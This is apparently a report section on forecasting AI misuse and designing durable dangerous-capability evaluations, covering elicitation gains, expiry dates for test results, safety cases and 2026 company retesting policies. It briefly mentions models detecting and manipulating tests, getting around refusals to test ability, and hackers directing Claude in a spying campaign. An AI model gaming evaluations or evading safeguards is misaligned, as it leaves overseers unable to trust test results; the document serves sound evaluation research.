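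After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They predicted that 7% of novices with models would succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These predicted gains are modest, and the virology forecast shows that expectations of slow progress can quickly prove wrong. But a model can get better at answering questions much faster than a beginner can learn to handle cells.

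### Clark's second thoughts about GPT-2

Jack Clark, one of the people behind OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2, concluded five years later that they had come too early. By then at Anthropic, Clark wrote in *Import AI 375* (2024) that every misuse OpenAI had listed had happened, but mostly with much better systems, much later and with less serious effects than OpenAI had expected. Clark added that the most disruptive use so far had been people filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, which OpenAI had not treated as a malicious use.

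Clark thought OpenAI had gone wrong by imagining "an evil OpenAI", an opponent with similar skills and resources. Few such organisations exist. Misuse became common only when simple interfaces such as ChatGPT made models easy for everyone else to use. Clark also regretted that OpenAI had listed some dangers, such as impersonation, without experiments to support them. The surveys comparing machine-written news with real news had been more helpful.

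Clark argued more broadly in the essay that people in AI are often right about what will eventually happen but have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. In Clark's view, this becomes a big problem when they use imagined future risks to justify present policies. Clark was particularly wary of licences for AI developers, restrictions on open models and a worldwide halt to development, because governments rarely give up powers once they have them.

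Clark suspected that OpenAI's caution had backfired by making other groups more eager to build and publish models like GPT-2. The evidence for this is mixed. Two Brown University students published a replica partly to show that they could, but Solaiman and colleagues described the teams behind Grover and CTRL, two of Clark's other examples, as sharing OpenAI's concern for responsible publication.

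A stronger argument is that training costs fell so fast that no company could have kept a model like GPT-2 out of other people's hands for long. Clark cited an estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and calculated that the same training would cost about $250 in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, put it at around $20.

Someone who favours precaution could reply that the feared abilities did arrive, so the warnings were early rather than false. Events since Clark wrote have strengthened this reply. Within fifteen months, state-backed hackers went from asking models for simple scripts to having Claude do most of the work in a spying campaign. A policy that waits until a harm is common may come too late to prevent it.

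But the reply is a better defense of the warnings than of the policy. OpenAI's nine-month delay did nothing to prevent misuse that began years later with other models. The most serious developments since 2024 have been in hacking, which OpenAI's 2019 list did not mention apart from phishing. Clark also accepted that strict regulation might become necessary if models kept improving as expected, but still supported a 2019 recommendation that governments systematically measure what AI systems can do. Governments can follow that recommendation without guessing when a particular danger will arrive.

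### Ability, timing and human behaviour

Early researchers were most accurate about what later models would be able to do. They expected models to become more coherent, controllable and useful, and were wrong mainly about the order in which the weaknesses would disappear. Their timing is harder to judge because they rarely gave dates. Forecasters who did give dates sometimes expected abilities to arrive years later than they did, while OpenAI had expected misuse years too early.

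Human behaviour was the largest source of error in these forecasts, and it helps explain both timing errors. OpenAI expected skilled opponents to exploit GPT-2 quickly, but most potential misusers needed something simpler. Its 2019 list of misuses covered news articles and social media posts, but not internal reports, which were the Russian operators' main use of ChatGPT in Latin America. The biology forecasters expected novices to turn good answers into good laboratory work, but very few did.

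DC Weekly's operators did not adopt a model until three years after GPT-3 appeared, so accurately forecasting when models would gain an ability would not have been enough to predict when people would misuse it.

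## Designing dangerous-capability evaluations that last

Forecasters have misjudged by years when models would gain particular abilities, so evaluators can't rely on predictions of when a reassuring result will go out of date. But they can record how hard the testers tried, how far the model was from being dangerous, and when somebody should test again. Few early assessments included all of this, and we can check whether it would have helped by looking at what happened later.

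### How much a failed test proves

A failed test shows only that one team couldn't get the model to succeed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts it used. In Georgetown's test of newspaper styles, for example, GPT-2 did better after half an hour of fine-tuning than GPT-3 did with prompting.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how large the gains usually are from improvements made after a model's main training. It reviewed five kinds: giving the model tools, writing better prompts, adding software that organises its work (scaffolding), generating many answers and choosing the best, and fine-tuning the model on better data.

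They compared these methods using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If giving a model a web browser raises its score on a test as much as training it with five times the computing power would, the browser's gain on that test is 5. In general, if training the original model took computing power *C*, and matching the improved score by training alone would have taken *C′*, the gain is *C′*/*C*.

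| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | More than 20 on questions about facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times as high |
| Running a model as an agent that tests and revises its own code | More than 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times as high |
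| Generating 100 answers and having a second model pick one | More than 26 on maths problems | About 0.05% | 200 times as high |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements had a gain above 5. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million. At 0.01% of that, fine-tuning would cost $5,000, so many people could afford to improve a model even though only a few companies could afford to build it.

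These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the papers they drew on may have mostly reported tests on which a new method did well. A gain on a test can also be large because extra training hardly improves the score. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure but thought the figures were informative together. None of the tests in the table measured a dangerous ability, so the gain on a harmful task could be larger or smaller.

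They recommended that evaluators use the best available improvements and still treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) takes the same position.

According to Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, fine-tuning gives the best evidence that a model lacks an ability. The testers do the task themselves and train the model on records of their work. If the model still fails, that is much stronger evidence than failure when it is only prompted. It isn't proof, because the testers may have supplied too few examples, or the model might have succeeded by a method nobody demonstrated. OpenAI excluded custom fine-tuning from its 2023 study of GPT-4, so the study could not provide this evidence.

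Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, argue that how hard testers try to draw out a model's capabilities should depend on who might misuse it. Limited effort may be enough if the concern is amateurs. If the concern is a government, testers should keep improving their prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little benefit. Even then, a government may have better training data, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Limited effort now looks risky even when the concern is amateurs, because they can download agent software that experts have built.

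Low success rates can be misleading too. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. That may be enough for a hacker, who can see which attempt worked, but it is less useful to someone growing a virus, who may not find out for weeks that an instruction was wrong. Davidson and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2023 policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time.

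Testers can show whether they tried hard enough by reporting scores at several levels of effort. If a model's score rises from 20 to 26 to 31 each time they double the number of attempts, they haven't found its limit. If the scores are 29, 30 and 30, more attempts probably won't help, although a new tool might.

### A margin and an expiry date

A result's useful life depends on how close the model came to being dangerous and how fast models are improving. Suppose a model scores *s* on a test, and a score of *T* would be dangerous. Let *g* be the points that better elicitation could add today, and *v* the points that the best models gain each month. The remaining margin is *T* − *s* − *g*, so the reassurance should last for

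(*T* − *s* − *g*) / *v* months.

If *s* is 30, *g* is 10 and *T* is 70, the margin is 30 points. At a growth rate of 3 points a month, the result remains valid for ten months. At 6 points a month, it remains valid for only five, even though the test contained no mistakes. If better elicitation could add 40 points instead of 10, there is no margin, even though the model scored less than half of the dangerous level.

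This expiry date applies to claims about the best available models, such as "AI can't yet do this". A claim about a specific model can last longer, because the model's parameters stay the same unless someone trains it further. For such a claim, *v* covers only improvements in tools, prompting and fine-tuning. OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 added little to existing hacking tools may still be true of GPT-4, but is no longer true of the best models.

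The reliability threshold, *T*, is the hardest number to choose, but trying to choose it can reveal a weak argument. OpenAI's researchers set no such threshold when they assessed GPT-3 in 2020. If they had set one near 25% usable drafts, Musser's later break-even estimate, they would have had to measure GPT-3's share of usable drafts, and would probably have found that it already exceeded the threshold.

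### Why growth is uneven

The formula assumes steady growth, but companies release models at intervals, so the best score may stay flat for months and then jump. AISI's time horizons for hacking provide a test case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Suppose an evaluator had set the danger level at eight hours, which is 30 times as long, or almost five doublings.

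AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would have given the evaluator more than three years. Its February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months would have given almost two. But Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, about half a year after Sonnet 4.5, completed every attempt at AISI's tasks of eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best hacking model of its time, so this comparison may exaggerate the speed of progress. Even so, an expiry date based on the trend would have been much too late.

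Growth also looks uneven when a test gives credit only for completing the whole task. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model's chance of getting each step right rises by one percentage point a month, from 90% to 98%.

| Month | Success at each step | Success at the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 91% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 97% | 38% |
| 8 | 98% | 52% |

In the first month, the score for the whole attack rises by about 1.5 points. An evaluator who assumed this rate would continue and set the danger level at 52% would expect the result to last almost three years, but it would last eight months. Projecting from the success rate at each step would have correctly predicted eight months, because that rate rises steadily in this example.

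Clymer and colleagues recommend testing models on parts of a dangerous task and on easier versions of it, so that evaluators can see the margin shrinking. This helps most when a model always fails the full task. In the 2025 laboratory trial of novices, for example, very few people in either group completed all the core tasks, but the researchers could still compare the groups on 22 separate steps.

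Because *v* is so uncertain, evaluators should use its highest plausible value instead of the average. They should also retest before the expiry date if a much better model or tool appears.

### Room to improve and tests that others can repeat

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish them. GPT-2's credibility ratings had this problem in 2019, as did some hacking tests in 2026. Saturation also makes progress look slower than it is, because scores have almost no room to rise. An evaluator who used that slow growth as *v* would set the retest date too late.

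A test can also be so hard that every model scores zero, which hides whether the best one is close to succeeding. AISI's graded hacking tasks avoided this because the easier ones showed models improving before any could complete an expert task. Evaluators can extend such a scale by adding harder tasks before the best models reach the top, and can keep scores comparable by running the old and new tasks together on several models.

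Evaluators also need to keep the procedure the same. OpenAI's security experts described what GPT-4 could do but didn't publish tasks that someone could give to the next model. AISI solves this problem by fixing the software and token limit. But a fixed procedure can understate what newer models can do, since they often benefit more from extra time and better tools.

The solution is to test each important model twice. A run with fixed effort measures the growth rate, *v*, but reporting it alone would make the model look weaker than it is. A second run, with as much effort as the testers can manage, gives the best estimate of the model's ability, *s*, and allows a smaller *g*. If only this second run were reported, it would be hard to tell how much of an improvement came from the model and how much from the testers.

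### Human comparison groups

A model's score is easier to interpret if readers know how people do on the same test. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold by measuring how well people at different skill levels perform using only internet search. A model crosses an important threshold if it helps a technical person without security training perform at the level of a junior security professional. Such experiments are imperfect because volunteers may be less motivated than attackers.

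Of the early biology studies, the 2023 student exercise had no comparison group, and the two trials in early 2024 were too small to rule out an important effect.

Comparing each model only with the one before can hide the total gain, as with GPT-2's staged release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both dealt with this by using a baseline from a fixed year. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons takes the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For its threshold on new kinds of weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

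Comparing a model with the tools available on a fixed date helps measure how much risk AI has added in total. Evaluators also need to compare it with current tools to see whether releasing it would add risk when similar models are already available.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Some causes of failure are much easier to remove than others. Testers can often identify the cause by changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the model then succeeds.

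| Possible cause | How to check | What could remove the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | Repeat the test without safeguards | A trick that gets around refusals, or an open model |
| It lacked information | Give it documents or web search | Connecting the model to a search engine |
| It lost track of a long task | Split the task up, or let the model keep notes | Better software around the model |
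| It made one mistake that spoiled the rest | Correct the mistake and let it continue | A small improvement in the model, or a tool that catches the mistake |
| It failed most steps even with help | Fine-tune it on demonstrations | Probably a more capable model |

Several early assessments would have been more informative if they had tested why the models failed. Repeating RAND's 2024 trial with the models' safeguards removed, for example, could have shown whether the models were unable to help or merely refused. OpenAI blamed GPT-4's poor hacking partly on its short context window. Its experts could have checked this by asking the model to build exploits for programs short enough to fit easily in the window. If it still failed, a longer window would not have been enough to fix the problem.

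These checks can miss causes that act together. If a model needs both a tool and better judgement about when to use it, testers who supply only the tool could wrongly conclude that the tool doesn't matter. They should therefore also try several kinds of help at once.

### Writing about what a model cannot do

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes how researchers make language models seem weaker than they are, often to avoid hype. One example involves a 2017 study in which a simple program altered reading tests in ways that fooled leading systems but not people. The best system in that study scored 39 on the hardest version. A 2019 system scored 69, but researchers continued to cite the 2017 result as a weakness of current systems.

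Bowman also sampled ten language-model analysis papers at random from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after summer 2019, and half studied only BERT, a 2018 model. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%. Someone who read only the papers on BERT would have badly misjudged the technology of 2021.

Other failures come from how researchers build a test. Some tests contain only questions that a particular model got wrong, which guarantees that the model scores zero. That score is almost useless for estimating how often the model fails on ordinary questions.

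Bowman proposed that researchers reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. Bowman applied this rule only to failures because developers deliberately carry successes over to the next generation of models and try to get rid of failures.

Bowman's rule works well against citing old models as if they were new, but it isn't enough for misuse assessments. GPT-4 was among the best models when OpenAI published its system card in March 2023, so the conclusion would have gone out of date even if OpenAI had followed the rule perfectly. Readers also need to know what would make the conclusion stop applying.

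McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) provide a fuller checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed with advice from 23 experts. It covers tests of chemical and biological knowledge, though they think other fields could easily adapt it. They ask companies to report the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. Companies should also say which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they decided this in advance, and how they expect models to perform in the near future.

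McCaslin and colleagues point out that their standard measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests. A company could follow it fully and still describe a poor test, but outsiders could more easily see that the test was poor.

Here is how OpenAI could have written its finding about GPT-4 and hacking.

| Part | Rewritten finding |
|---|---|
| Model | Versions of GPT-4 from before its March 2023 release, including one with few safeguards |
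| Effort | Outside security experts tried the model without custom fine-tuning, with the hours, prompts and tools listed |
| Result | GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities and write realistic phishing messages, but performed poorly at building exploits and did not improve on existing tools for finding vulnerabilities or moving through networks |
| Likely cause | Invented facts and a short context window, and possibly weak programming, since it solved only 3 of 45 hard practice problems |
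| Condition | The finding may not apply if GPT-4 can run code and test its own exploits, and it doesn't apply to stronger models |
| Retest | When users can connect the model to such tools, when a stronger model is ready, or in September 2023, whichever comes first |

OpenAI's GPT-4 system card contains much of this information, but not the details of effort or the retest date. September 2023 is six months after publication, the interval at which OpenAI now reviews its reports. Companies began connecting models to browsers and other tools around when GPT-4 came out, so the condition about tools would have required a retest almost immediately.

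Regular retesting would probably have given useful warning. Testing the best models every six months from September 2023 would have allowed four rounds before a model first completed one of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks in April 2025. Evaluators could have seen the models improving at easier tasks, although they could not have predicted the exact date.

### Safety cases based on inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use them. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds of argument a developer can make about an AI model: that it is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls prevent it from causing one, that it behaves well even though it could cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

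Goemans and colleagues described in detail how a developer could make an inability argument for hacking. The developer first identifies the easiest ways someone could use the model to cause serious harm, such as helping a technical person with no security training attack critical infrastructure. It then chooses tasks that stand in for those attacks and sets the scores that would show a dangerous improvement. Finally, it tests the model and gives evidence that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

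They also want developers to list "defeaters", or reasons the argument might fail. For example, the chosen tasks may not represent real attacks, or attackers may find better elicitation methods than the testers did. The developer should keep watching for new kinds of attack, revise the case if the threat changes, and have a plan for taking the model offline in an emergency. Developers cannot withdraw an open model after people have downloaded it, so its safety case has to cover threats further into the future.

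This format could have prevented some of the broad conclusions people drew from the early studies. For instance, to claim that GPT-3 was useless to propagandists, someone would have had to show that it failed at the easiest useful task. Writing short posts was an obvious candidate, and the Georgetown researchers found GPT-3 excellent at it.

But a tidy argument can look more certain than it is. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that later versions could use probabilities. If an argument depends on five independent claims and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is 59%.

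Clymer and colleagues limit a safety case to a fixed period of use, after which the developer has to make the case again. They rate inability arguments as practical and potentially strong, but poorly suited to very capable systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first but not in the long run, since models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds.

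In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out critical hacking abilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. A developer in that position has to rely on other arguments, such as safeguards and control over access. Those arguments can also stop holding, for example when an open model with similar abilities appears.

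### The retesting rules of 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have policies for tracking their models' dangerous abilities. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to explain how it complies with the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

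| Policy | Regular review | Reasons for an earlier review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models | Releasing a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analysed |
| OpenAI, including its rules for the EU code | A decision every six months on whether to update the reports on its most capable models | Further training, new uses or a serious incident that undermines the reasons for accepting the risk |
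| Google DeepMind | Checks throughout a model's life for dangerous levels of ability | Early-warning tests, with protective measures starting before a model reaches a threshold |

Anthropic's regular reports can catch a series of improvements that are each too small to require an earlier review. But Anthropic decides for itself whether a new model is "significantly" more capable.

OpenAI's rules come close to setting a written expiry condition for each reassurance about a model's risk. When the company accepts a model's remaining risk, it records the foreseeable conditions that could invalidate its reasons. It can also run smaller tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. Outsiders could check these judgements more easily if OpenAI published the conditions along with its conclusions.

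OpenAI doesn't consider a six-monthly update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the EU code. The exemption for unchanged capabilities could cause problems if OpenAI looks only at its own changes to the model, because users may find better prompts or build better agent software that can make the same model more dangerous.

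Six months may also be too long when capabilities grow quickly. In the worked example with a growth rate of 6 points a month, the result expired after five months. If hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months. A fixed interval is still useful as a maximum, but the next test should come sooner if the last one found only a small margin.

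Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" to parts of its framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, considers them an improvement but criticises the company for relying on its own judgement with little external accountability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of company policies, shows that nine policies cover how often to run evaluations but only seven cover elicitation.

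Anthropic no longer gives much advance detail about its thresholds. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a dangerous level. The 2026 policy calls for strong arguments that risks are low, and says that Anthropic can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Leaving the evaluations open lets Anthropic use better ones as they appear, but makes it hard for outsiders to calculate how close a model is to a threshold.

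### Cost, secrecy and false alarms

Evaluators can't repeat every test every few months. The 2025 laboratory trial needed 153 participants and eight weeks, and a trial large enough to detect moderate effects would need many more people. Evaluators could instead run automated tests often and repeat the laboratory trial when the test results change sharply. This works only if the automated tests predict the outcome that matters. In biology, models' scores on written questions rose much faster than novices' success in the laboratory, so a rule based on those scores could lead to many unnecessary trials.

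Publishing an evaluation can also help attackers. They can learn from a detailed account of elicitation how to get more out of a model, and an example of a successful answer may itself be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that companies leave the sensitive parts out of the published report, show them to an independent body such as AISI, and publish that body's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the reviewer, but they know someone outside the company has seen the evidence.

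Commercial pressure is harder to deal with. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators might choose tasks on which a model does badly so that the company can release it. Goldstein and Sastry add that employees who expect a release may play down risks or avoid testing for new ones, and that confidentiality agreements may stop outside testers from speaking publicly. An expiry date also tempts a company to assume slow growth so that it can postpone a retest. Independent reviewers should therefore check the tasks, the threshold and the growth estimate before testing begins. McCaslin and colleagues also ask companies to state how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release, since rushed staff are more likely to miss something.

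Another difficulty is that models may behave differently when they detect a test. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't guarantee it will always meet its recommendations on misaligned AI, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

Wide safety margins also produce false alarms. If a model scores 55, the danger level is 70, and evaluators allow 20 points for better elicitation, they would treat the model as potentially dangerous even if nobody ever raised its score above 60. If the company then withheld it, doctors, programmers and people defending computer networks would lose a useful tool for no benefit. Jack Clark's regret about OpenAI's early warnings over GPT-2 illustrates the downside of such caution.

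The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does next. If a model enters the safety margin, the company can first run more thorough tests, and then limit only the risky uses if the concern remains. Withholding the whole model makes more sense when a mistaken release would be hard to reverse, as with an open model.
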